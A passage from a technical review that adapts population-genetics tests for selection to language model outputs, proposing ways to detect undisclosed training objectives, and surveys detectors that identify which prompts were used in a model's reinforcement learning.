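| Catch | Drift not rejected (*P* = 0.78) | Drift | Selection |
| Light | Selection (*P* = 0.003) | Selection | Selection |

The methods agree more on the ranking of the verbs than on individual verdicts, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 between their results. That makes them more useful for finding verbs worth investigating than for settling whether people preferred a particular form.

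Comparing groups of verbs can also provide evidence about the cause of selection. Guerrero Montero and colleagues suspected that speakers avoid adding "-ed" to verbs that already end in "d" or "t" because the result repeats a similar sound. In Google's books, 9 of 19 such verbs showed selection towards the irregular form, compared with 7 of 34 other verbs (*P* = 0.031). This is moderate evidence for a specific preference, which a test of one verb can't provide.

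The researchers also checked their method on changes with a known cause. Spain's language academy reformed the spelling of Spanish several times, and the researchers averaged the share of old spellings over five sets of 16 to 27 words. They then used the method to look for the year in which the strength of selection changed, without giving it the dates of the reforms.

| Spelling change | Reform | Year detected |
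|---|---|---|
| "ss" to "s" | 1763 | 1775 |
| "x" to "j" | 1815 | 1825 |
| "y" to "i" | 1815 | 1815 |
| Accent added | 1881 | 1890 |
| Accent removed | 1881 | 1880 |

Every estimate is within 12 years of the reform, which is good for data in five-year bins. But in the second and third cases, the old spelling was already disappearing before the academy acted, and selection against it was weaker after the detected date than before. The academy may have been endorsing a change that writers had already begun. The method also found dates that match no documented reform. These could be real shifts in attitude or false alarms. The study had no comparison set of words with unchanged spelling rules, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

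## Where the tests fail on language model outputs

The tests for words and customs could rely on inheritance because people copy forms they have read or heard. Answers sampled from one fixed model are not copied from one another, which undermines the calculations behind most genetic tests.

### What the tests assume

| Assumption | DNA | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The sites are given | Sites are positions in the genome | The analyst decides whether to count words, opening phrases or ideas |
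| Sites line up across the sample | Two copies of a gene match at most positions | Two answers usually have nothing to line up after their first different word |
| The sample has a family tree | Any two sequences share an ancestor | Answers from a fixed model are independent draws |
| Each variant arises once | A mutation rarely hits the same position twice | Any number of answers can use the same word independently |
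| Linkage weakens with distance | Recombination separates distant variants | The first word can affect the last, and a grader often gives the whole answer one score |
| Analysts can tell which variant is new | A related species shows the older letter | Only a reference model shows what was common before |

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses "I like chocolate" and "I prefer ice cream" to illustrate the problem of lining up texts. An analyst can compare "like" with "prefer" because both follow "I", but the later words follow different text and have no counterparts in the other sentence. Yax and colleagues therefore treat each prompt as a gene and the start of the model's reply as a variant of that gene. This makes every reply comparable but ignores the rest of a long answer. The analyst must also choose the prompts, a choice they call "somehow arbitrary".

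The missing family tree is a more serious problem. Geneticists derive the 1/*i* rule for the site frequency spectrum by following mutations down the branches of a tree. Independent draws can follow the same rule, but only in a special case. A feature with probability *p* appears in *i* of *n* outputs with a binomial probability. For the expected number of features with *i* appearances to be *θ*/*i* at every sample size, the features' probabilities must have a density of *θ*/*p*, because

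∫₀¹ (*n* choose *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ (*θ*/*p*) d*p* = *θ*/*i*.

Mutation and drift together produce that density in a population. A language model's probabilities come from its training, so there is no reason to expect them to follow the same density.

Neutral theory applies more directly to a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, but the expected diversity then depends on the chain's training history, which outsiders rarely know. Gilestro calculates that if each generation is also trained on *m* fresh samples of real data, about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the diversity survives in the long run. This holds for a training set of any size, as long as the real samples are a small minority of it. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, but with none it all eventually disappears. An examiner who doesn't know how much human text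 the developer added therefore can't say how much diversity to expect.

### The same model, opposite results

Tajima's *D* compares two estimates of diversity that agree on average in a neutral population. They need not agree for independent outputs. Suppose an analyst chooses 20 features, such as particular words, and the model includes each in 10% of its outputs, independently of the others. A feature varies within the sample unless it appears in every output or in none, so the expected number of variable features in *n* outputs is

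20(1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ).

Two outputs differ at any one feature with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The average pairwise difference, *π*, is therefore 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 at every sample size. The table shows the results when the counts equal their expected values.

| Outputs | Variable features | Watterson's estimate | *π* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
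| 1,000 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | +0.8 |
| 100,000 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 3.6 | +2.2 |

Only the sample size changed, yet *D* went from negative to positive at about 146 outputs and ended above 2, where geneticists would start to suspect selection or an unusual population history. Watterson's estimate divides the number of variable sites by *a*₁, which grows with sample size because larger samples of DNA keep turning up rare variants. With a list of 20 features, that number stops growing once all of them have appeared, so the estimate falls as outputs are added and *D* rises.

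The choice of features can also reverse the result. The 1,000 outputs with a *D* of +0.8 show a slight shortage of rare variants. If the analyst also counts 200 rarer words, each with a 0.1% chance of appearing in an output, about 126 of them will appear in the sample. They raise Watterson's estimate to 19.6 but *π* only to 4.0, so *D* falls to −2.3, which indicates a significant excess of rare variants.

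The usual cutoffs for *D* are wrong too. In a neutral population with a *θ* of 3.6, *π* has a standard deviation of about 2.0 even in a large sample, because all the sequences share one family tree. Independent outputs share no tree, so the standard deviation of *π* in this example is about 0.07 across samples of 1,000. A fall in *π* from 3.6 to 2.6 would be unremarkable in genetics but is about 15 standard deviations for the model's outputs. Changes in those outputs are therefore much easier to detect, provided that the examiner knows the starting value.

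### Word frequencies are already skewed

Word frequencies in ordinary text are much more uneven than those of the 20 features in the example. According to *Zipf's law*, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*^*α*, where *r* is its rank from most to least common and *α* is often near 1. This skew can arise without a preference for any word. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives such a law for strings of random letters and spaces. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words but makes any particular word less likely. If the 26 letters are equally common and one character in five is a space, *α* is about 1.07.

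*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Beyond the 2,000 most common words, the slope *α* was 1.70 for the human answers and 1.79 for ChatGPT's. A slope of *α* corresponds to a density of word probabilities proportional to *p*^(−1−1/*α*), which is always steeper than the 1/*p* of a neutral population. If the measured slopes continued indefinitely, independent draws would give 4.9 words that appear once for every word that appears twice with the human slope, and 4.5 with ChatGPT's, compared with 2 in a neutral population. Tests based on the spectrum would therefore tend to find too many rare variants in both kinds of text, whether or not anyone had optimized the text.

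Huang and colleagues also found that model text usually used common words more evenly than human text did, which they connect with training on human preferences. But they compared human text with finished models, so they can't separate the effect of that training from everything else that shaped the models. Comparing each model with a version from before the preference training would be a better test.

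### What researchers have tried

No published study seems to use these tests to look for selection in language model outputs. Four preprint searches found only applications to human language, such as the reanalysis of English verbs by Karjus and colleagues. The searches could have missed studies that use other names for the tests, so they are only moderate evidence that no such study exists.

The closest work uses genetics for other purposes. Yax and colleagues measure how closely models are related. For each pair of models, they multiply the probabilities that the two give to the same reply, add up the products over all replies and prompts, and scale the total so that identical models score 1. Suppose one model answers "oak" 90% of the time and "maple" 10%, and another answers each half the time. Their similarity is

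(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5)/√(0.82 × 0.50) = 0.78.

The negative logarithm of this value is their genetic distance. With 128 prompts and 32 replies to each, the method largely recovered the known families among 111 open models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reused the distance to study which models make the same mistakes. But the distance between a model and its reference doesn't show why they differ, because the same new frequencies give the same distance whether a lower temperature or a grader produced them.

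*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) and Riis both use the theory of drift to describe how known processes would affect diversity. Neither offers a test for inferring an unknown process from the outputs.

### Four possible replacements

An examiner can still use the reasoning behind the genetic tests. The designs in the table are proposals, and their error rates are unknown.

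| Proposal | Genetic counterpart | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with its reference model | Simulating a neutral population | Outputs from both models under the same settings |
| Compare the loss of diversity across prompts | HKA test | The same, for many prompts |
| Compare features that the grader can read with features that it can't | McDonald–Kreitman test | A reference model and knowledge of what the grader reads |
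| Follow a variant through training | Frequency increment test | At least three checkpoints, preferably many more |

### Using the reference model as the null

The examiner gives both models the same prompts, draws the same number of outputs from each and calculates the difference in diversity. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the examiner pools the two models' outputs for each prompt, splits them randomly into two equal groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this a few thousand times. This *permutation test* doesn't require a family tree and works however skewed the word frequencies are.

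Comparing a suspect model with a reference model requires closely matched samples. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, checked whether sequences generated by Pythia-12B, an open model, appeared in its training text. With ordinary sampling, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 71% at a temperature of 0.5. An examiner who sampled the two models at different temperatures could therefore mistake the effect of temperature for the effect of training.

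Repetition counts also depend on text length. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) counts repeats by subtracting the number of distinct sequences of a given length from the total number of sequences of that length. "Banana" contains five two-letter sequences, three of them distinct, so it has two repeats. As long as repeats are rare, their expected number grows with the square of the text's length. The GPT-5 texts in the study averaged about 601,000 characters and the GPT-3.5 Turbo texts about 35,000, and this difference alone could multiply the repeats by nearly 300. Tanaka-Ishii therefore compared each set with human texts of similar length.

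The two samples also need the same mix of prompts. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that could reason in more than one style on two kinds of problem, evaluation and inversion. When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the mix, close to the same share of answers used forward-style reasoning. The models had learned which style suited each kind of problem, so the mix alone made one style look favoured.

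Even with matched samples, a significant difference shows only that something changed the model. Finding no difference is also hard to interpret, because the reference model may already have the habit being tested for. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing those words. Comparing GPT-5.5 with a copy saved after that fine-tuning could therefore miss a habit that a reward had created in an earlier model.

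A change in which answer is most common can be more informative than a loss of diversity. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that when a question is considered on its own, training that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. Such training can raise "oak" from 55% to 95%, but it can't make "maple" overtake "oak". If "maple" does overtake "oak" when the disclosed grader scores both the same, something else probably distinguished them. The cause could be a hidden objective, a change in the training data, or the influence of other questions. In Hwang and Hwang's experiments, the leading answer to some questions changed because those questions shared parameters with others.

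### Using other prompts as controls

A version of the HKA test for text would use prompts in place of genes. Suppose the effective number of answers falls to about 60% of its reference value on most prompts but to 15% on prompts about one company. A general cause such as clipping might explain the drop to 60%, but the larger drop on the company prompts would need a further explanation.

Prompts differ in how much diversity they can lose. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 Python problems that it had not trained on. The model solved 73 of them in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one kind of training. The other 55 problems could not have shown a loss on this measure, because the model started with at most one kind of solution to each. Dividing each prompt's diversity by its reference value helps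 correct for these differences, but a prompt that starts with only one answer provides no information and should be left out.

A more fundamental difficulty is that prompts, unlike separate genes, share the model's parameters, so training on one can change the answers to another. Hwang and Hwang trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions, rewarding answers that agreed with the model's other answers to the same question. The questions had different correct answers, but the model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. Hwang and Hwang therefore treat each training run as one observation instead of 64.

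Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how this can happen. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model's preference on question *i* is

*zᵢ* = *uᵢ* + *λv*,

where *uᵢ* affects only that question, *v* affects all of them and *λ* is the strength of the shared effect. With *N* training questions, each *uᵢ* receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, while *v* collects a signal from every question. Adding questions slows the individual preferences but not the shared one. Above a critical number of questions, the shared preference wins and every question gets the same answer. If the model starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers and *λ* is 0.1, Ding's formula and simulations put that number at about 500.

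Ding also trained a small network in which the shared component could be removed. Removing it prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Both studies rewarded the model for agreeing with itself, which makes a shared preference especially likely to grow. Grading each answer against the correct one would counteract that growth.

An ordinary reward can nevertheless spread a habit to other prompts, as happened with the word "goblin". If, to use invented figures, its use rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1% to 0.4% without it, a test that compared proportional changes would find no difference, because both rose fourfold. Comparing current levels, as OpenAI first did, would still show a difference, but it is a weaker control because a prompt that asks for playful language would probably increase the word's use even without a reward.

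The loss of diversity does not always spread fully to the control prompts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that entropy fell less on prompts from outside the training domain. If half of the loss reaches the controls, the comparison can detect only the other half.

Similar prompts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the changes on *m* suspect prompts have an average correlation of *ρ*, after subtracting the change on the controls, they are worth

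*m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent prompts. With 64 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Repeating the training several times would reveal how strongly the prompts move together, but only a developer can do that.

### Using features that the grader can't read

The nearest equivalent in text to a silent mutation is a feature that the grader can't detect. If a program checks only the final answer, the wording of the reasoning is a natural candidate. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that under such a reward the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected score. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples limits that movement because it trains the model to match the examples.

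The examiner would sort features into readable and unreadable ones, match them for starting frequency, and count how many had become nearly universal since the reference model. In an invented example, 12 readable features are now nearly universal and 20 still vary, while 6 unreadable features are nearly universal and 40 still vary. The neutrality index is

(20/40)/(12/6) = 0.25,

which would suggest that the grader was responsible for about three quarters of the readable features that became universal.

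That conclusion depends on the grader not affecting the unreadable features, but experiments show that it often does. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models on several sets of mathematical solutions with distinctive formats, then rewarded only correct final answers. The models quickly settled on one set's format. One 150-million-parameter model initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format in 28%, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM during the first pass through the training problems. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on that format instead, although TinyGSM answers were initially more accurate. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM even became more consistent in the quotation marks it used around code comments.

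This kind of training can make single quotation marks more common even if the grader doesn't check them, because one score applies to the whole answer and reinforces every feature of a correct one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and single quotation marks appear in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the correct answers raises the share with single quotation marks from 50% to 60%. This is hitchhiking without recombination to limit it, since a feature at the start of an answer is reinforced as much as one next to the result.

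Hitchhiking can completely hide the grader's effect. If it makes 12 more of the unreadable features in the invented example nearly universal, 18 are nearly universal and 28 still vary. The index becomes (20/28)/(12/18) = 1.07, which is about what it would be without selection. The McDonald–Kreitman test in genetics has a similar problem. *The Dynamics of Genetic Draft in Rapidly Adapting Populations* (2013) points out that the test assumes favoured mutations are rare and spread independently, which is false when many spread at once. The paper corrects the test by calculating how much extra diversity those mutations contribute. A correction for text would have to account for each feature's association with the score.

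An examiner who can run the grader could measure that association in the reference model's outputs and keep only the unreadable features that are equally common in high- and low-scoring answers. This would remove the direct form of hitchhiking but not the effect of shared parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on one mathematics problem and found that it used self-reflection terms more often in its answers to other tasks.

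An examiner looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it rewards, and so can't be sure which features are irrelevant to it and can serve as controls. Punctuation, for example, is a poor control if the objective rewards a house style. The examiner could instead propose a specific objective, choose features that should be irrelevant to it, and test only that hypothesis. A negative result would then provide little evidence about other objectives.

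### Following a variant through training

Sampling error is a weakness of historical data, but an examiner who applies the frequency increment test to checkpoints can reduce it by drawing more outputs. At a frequency of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 outputs per checkpoint and 0.16 points with 100,000. An examiner with access to the model's probabilities can read the frequency of a one-token answer exactly.

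The test's weak point is its null hypothesis, which assumes that a variant without an advantage is equally likely to rise or fall in frequency. Training can consistently favour the more common of two equally good answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) confirmed this effect in a toy environment with three equally rewarded correct outputs.

A rise in the more common answer can easily pass the test for selection. Suppose a model has two equally correct methods, and the more common one has frequencies of 0.60, 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90 at five equally spaced checkpoints. Rad and colleagues' equation for competing correct methods gives these frequencies at one choice of learning rate. The test correctly rejects drift (*t* = 5.4, *P* = 0.012), but an examiner would be wrong to conclude that the grader preferred this method. The test also treats successive changes as independent,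 but many optimizers carry part of each update into the next, so the changes are correlated and a random rise can look steady.

Karjus and colleagues suggest modeling the sampling of words instead of treating measured frequencies as exact, and Guerrero Montero and colleagues estimate the strength of selection and the amount of drift together. Both ideas would apply to checkpoints, but the null model would still have to include the advantage a word gets from being common. A developer could measure that advantage by training several copies of the reference model with only the disclosed grader. If "maple" rose faster in the suspect model than in any of the copies, the disclosed grader would be unlikely to explain the difference.

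## Telling which prompts were rewarded in training

Researchers have measured error rates for a narrower task, but not for the replacement tests proposed for language models. They train a model with reinforcement learning on a known list of problems, then check whether a detector can tell those problems from ones the model never trained on. If training reduces the variety of a model's answers most on the prompts where it rewards them, an examiner could find those prompts by their unusually similar answers, without knowing what the grader rewarded.

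Let *D* be the set of problems used in a model's reinforcement learning. Given the model and a problem *x*, the detector must decide whether *x* belongs to *D*. Security researchers call this *membership inference*. Problems in *D* are *seen* and all others are *unseen*, although either kind may have appeared in the pretraining data. Most of this work aims to detect *contamination*, in which test problems end up in the training data and inflate a model's test results.

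A detector gives each problem a score. Researchers usually summarize its performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a random seen problem scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, 15 seen and 15 unseen problems form 225 pairs, and a detector that scores the seen problem higher in 161 of them has an AUC of 0.72.

### Why probability is a poor guide

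Detectors for pretraining and fine-tuning data usually rely on *loss*, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. Both kinds of training make the texts used in training more probable, so a low loss suggests that the model has trained on the text. In RLVR, however, the model learns from its own answers and may never train on the worked solution that comes with a problem.

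Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared how well loss identifies training prompts after RLVR and after ordinary fine-tuning. They chose 128 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, that the open model Qwen2-7B solved on some attempts but not all. Half were added to a pool of 640 training prompts, and the other half were held out. Before training, the loss on the worked solutions separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.491. After two passes through the pool, the AUC was 0.494 with RLVR and 0.908 with ordinary fine-tuning. RLVR raised the loss by 0.56 nats on the seen problems and by almost exactly as much on the unseen ones.

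The model's accuracy distinguished seen problems from unseen ones slightly better. It rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on seen problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on unseen ones, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. More than half of that growth came from the model getting worse at unseen problems, and the 95% interval for the final gap, 0.8 to 15.9 points, barely excludes zero. Dai and colleagues did not test detectors based on diversity, so their result doesn't rule out that loss of diversity could help identify the rewarded prompts.

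*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to draw out text that a model learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Asking for a different answer

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the entropy of each next-token choice. After reinforcement learning, this entropy is near zero for most tokens and high for only a few. But low entropy alone did not reliably show that a problem had been seen in training, because the same pattern appeared on unseen problems. This fits the earlier evidence that a loss of diversity spreads beyond the training prompts.

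Tao and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can leave its usual line of reasoning when asked. Their method, *Self-Critique*, has three steps:

1. The model answers the problem, always taking the most likely token, and the examiner records the entropy at each token as a sequence *E*₁.
2. The examiner shows the model its own answer, asks for a solution that reasons differently, and records a second sequence, *E*₂.
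3. The examiner calculates how similar the two sequences are. A high similarity suggests that the model is stuck on one path and that the problem was in its training.

The score is

cos(*E*₁, *E*₂) × (shorter length)/(longer length),

where cos is the cosine similarity after adding zeros to the end of the shorter sequence. Suppose the first answer has entropies 0, 1, 0, 1 and the second has 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The cosine is 2/√6 = 0.82 and the length ratio is 0.8, so the score is 0.65. If the extra token came at the start instead, and the model was certain of it, the second sequence would be 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The score would then be zero, although the rest of the answer had not changed. Real sequences are longer and less regular, but the score still depends on how the two answers happen to line up.

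The method depends on showing the model its first answer. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional solution without showing that answer, detection accuracy fell almost to chance. The method also needs the probabilities of at least the few most likely tokens, which not every service provides.

*RL-MIA* is a benchmark built to test Self-Critique. It adds half the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a training set of 46,000 problems and holds out the other half. It does something similar with two kinds of logic puzzle, which a program can generate in any number. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model, while detectors designed for earlier stages of training averaged between 0.42 and 0.59.

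These test sets are small. Each AIME test has 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, and a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.90 for an AUC of 0.72. The logic tests have 50 of each. For the Qwen model on one of these tests, Tao and colleagues resampled the data and got an interval of 0.56 to 0.76.

Pretraining can also make rewarded prompts harder to detect, because a model may already give rigid answers to a problem it knows well, whether or not that problem was used in reinforcement learning. In another test, Tao and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on half of the test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that appear in many models' pretraining data. The AUC was 0.59 over all the problems but 0.88 over the tenth with the weakest signs of earlier exposure. A random tenth gave 0.54, so the smaller sample does not explain the improvement.

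### Measuring the closest answers

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured diversity more directly. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, about six passes through the data, and looked for three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the answers to the same problem. They then used a language model to sort these sequences into repeated reasoning, restatements of the problem and stock phrases. Repeated reasoning, such as the same equation or function definition, increased fastest.

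| Training step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reasoning fragments, seen problems | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Repeated reasoning fragments, unseen problems | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

Between steps 50 and 200, the number of fragments rose by 3,817 on problems seen in training and by 2,636 on unseen ones, about 70% as much. Only the remaining 30% or so of the growth on seen problems can help distinguish them from unseen ones.

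Zhang and colleagues grouped answer fragments that tended to occur together into clusters. Most seen problems had several clusters, each a recurring way of solving the problem, but 45% had only one or two, compared with 22% of unseen problems.

Their detector, *Min-kNN Distance*, looks for tight clusters. The examiner draws 32 answers to a problem and calculates the *edit distance* between every pair, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Turning "2 + 3 = 5" into "3 + 2 = 5" takes two substitutions among five symbols, so the distance is 0.4. The examiner then finds each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these 32 values:

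score = (*d*₍₁₎ + *d*₍₂₎ + … + *d*₍₁₀₎)/10.

A low score suggests a seen problem.

Nearest-neighbour distances can reveal clusters that an average over all pairs misses. Suppose four answers form two pairs, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 0.8 between answers from different pairs. The average over all six pairs is 0.57. Four unrelated answers that are all 0.57 apart have the same average, but their nearest-neighbour distances are 0.57 instead of 0.1. An older detector, CDD, also uses edit distance but compares each answer only with the model's most likely one. It averaged 0.47 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it misses clusters that don't contain that answer.

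Zhang and colleagues tested four released reasoning models whose training problems are public and four models they trained themselves on RL-MIA's logic puzzles. The table compares the AUC of Min-kNN Distance with those of Self-Critique and *perplexity*, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. Here perplexity measures the model's confidence in its own answers.

| Models | Min-kNN Distance | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
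|---|---|---|---|
| Four released models | 0.72 (0.66–0.76) | 0.67 (0.61–0.72) | 0.52 (0.48–0.58) |
| Four models trained on logic puzzles | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.53 (0.44–0.59) | 0.50 (0.43–0.54) |
| All eight | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Min-kNN Distance did best on every model. Its lowest AUC, 0.57, came from a test with 50 seen and 50 unseen puzzles and could be due to chance, but its other AUCs are too consistent for that. No other successful detector works from the model's outputs alone.

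Self-Critique's average of 0.51 is surprisingly low. On the same two kinds of logic puzzle and the same two starting models, Tao and colleagues reported an average of 0.66, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.50. Zhang and colleagues trained their own copies of the models and cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, and either difference might contribute to the gap. A method this sensitive to its setup would be hard to rely on for a model whose training is unknown.

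Three further tests explored the limits of Min-kNN Distance:

- **Rewording.** When another model paraphrased the seen problems, the AUC only fell from 0.72 to 0.71, so the trace does not depend on the exact wording of the prompt.
- **Distillation.** The detector scored 0.76 on a model that had learned by imitating the answers of a reasoning model. A flag therefore does not show that the model under examination went through reinforcement learning itself. It may have inherited the narrowness from its teacher, or repeated practice on the same problems may have made its answers more alike.
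- **Code.** On a model trained with both subjects, the AUC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for programming. Zhang and colleagues suggest that programs can vary more freely than mathematical solutions.

### Reading the model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of numbers. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for contamination in these representations instead of in the outputs. They expected a model that has memorized a problem to react little when someone rewords it but strongly when key information is missing.

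LaRA generates several similar questions, blanks out important information in the original and in each similar question, and takes three measurements at every layer:

- how far the original's representation moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions
- whether it moves in the same direction as they do
- how much it varies when the blanked question is reworded.

It then compares each value with those from problems known to be unseen and averages the deviations.

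Gwak and colleagues tested three released models, each with 30 problems from its own training set and 30 from AIME 2026. The table shows the AUC and the share of seen problems that LaRA detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model | AUC | Seen problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 46% |
| Eurus | 0.63 | 19% |
| Olmo | 0.54 | 4% |

The result for Olmo is no better than flagging problems at random. The other detection rates are rough, because limiting false alarms to 5% of 30 unseen problems allows only one, so one or two unusual problems can determine the cutoff. Resampling gave an interval of 3% to 44% for the 19% detection rate on Eurus. Self-Critique again varied widely, with AUCs of 0.70 on Eurus, 0.44 on LIMR and 0.42 on Olmo. Access to the model's internals therefore gave no consistent advantage over comparing answers, although nobody has run LaRA and Min-kNN Distance on the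 same problems.

### Were the seen problems easier?

In many of these tests, the seen and unseen problems came from different sources. For the four released models, Zhang and colleagues took seen problems from each model's training set and unseen ones from competitions and benchmarks such as AIME and Omni-Math. If the unseen problems were harder, the model would probably make more mistakes on them, and wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. The detector could then succeed by identifying easy problems rather than seen ones.

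A difference in sources between the two groups of prompts seems to explain some of perplexity's success. Its average AUC was 0.67 on the released models but 0.53 on the logic puzzles, where both groups of prompts came from the same kind of source. The average for Min-kNN Distance fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, so a difference in sources seems to explain little of its success. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two sets of models also differ in size, training and subject.

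A better check would be to run the detector on each model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the AUC were already 0.7, training would have contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues don't report this check, but their counts of repeated fragments provide some of the same information. At step 50, the counts for seen and unseen problems were almost equal, and the gap appeared later, as expected if training caused it.

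Gwak and colleagues did examine the earlier models, and found a large difference in difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the model from which Eurus was built solved 8 of the 30 seen problems within five attempts but only 1 of the 30 unseen ones. For LIMR the figures were 6 and 0. Consider a crude detector that flags a problem whenever that earlier model could solve it. A yes-or-no detector's AUC is

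(1 + detection rate − false alarm rate)/2,

which is 0.62 for the Eurus problems and 0.60 for the LIMR problems. LaRA's 0.63 on Eurus is hardly better than a detector that knows nothing about the training. Its 0.80 on LIMR is harder to explain this way.

Gwak and colleagues also gave LaRA a fairer test, using the RL-MIA logic puzzles, where seen and unseen problems come from the same source. They trained Eurus and LIMR further on the puzzles and measured LaRA's AUC after one and two passes. The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.72 for Eurus and between 0.78 and 0.82 for LIMR. Differences in difficulty are therefore unlikely to account for all of LaRA's success.

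*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined both safeguards by taking seen and unseen problems from the same mathematics benchmark and comparing each trained model with its reference model. Its detector, DIBA, draws eight answers from each model and measures how much accuracy and token probabilities have changed. DIBA had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 on four trained models. Entropy had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.65, even in versions that used the reference model, which supports Tao and colleagues' conclusion that low entropy is not enough.

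These figures are close to a best case. DIBA learned how to weigh its measurements from problems labelled as seen or unseen, which an outside examiner would rarely have. The models also trained for up to 60 passes through the problems, compared with two in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Early in training, DIBA did little better than guessing, and it improved as the model became more accurate on seen problems than on unseen ones.

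Liu and colleagues also divided the problems by how the models performed on them.

| Problems | AUC on the four trained models |
|---|---|
| Both models always right | 0.49–0.55 |
| Both models always wrong | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so training on a problem that the model always solves can have almost no detectable effect. Such problems can also cause false alarms in any detector that looks for similar answers, because a model may answer an easy question similarly every time even if it never trained on it. Most of DIBA's false alarms were on problems that the reference model already handled well.

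### How many flags would be right?

An examiner who flags a problem wants to know how likely it is that the model really trained on it. The AUC does not answer this, because the answer also depends on how many problems are contaminated. If a share *c* of them is contaminated, and the detector flags a share *s* of the seen problems and a share *f* of the unseen ones, the share of flags that are right is

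*cs*/[*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*].

LaRA's best result on the three released models was 46% detection with 5% false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 problems were contaminated, a detector with those rates would flag 46 of the 100 contaminated problems and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 46 of 541 flags, or 8.5%, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, nearly 10% of the problems would have to be contaminated.

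The table shows the same calculation for other detectors. Zhang and colleagues don't report detection rates for Min-kNN Distance, so the rate in the second row is an estimate based on the assumption that the scores of seen and unseen problems follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUC of 0.70 then corresponds to a detection rate of 18% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Detector | Seen problems detected | False alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
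|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA, best released model | 46% | 5% | 46 | 495 | 8.5% |
| Min-kNN Distance, estimated | 18% | 5% | 18 | 495 | 3.6% |
| DIBA, weakest model | 7.3% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 42% |
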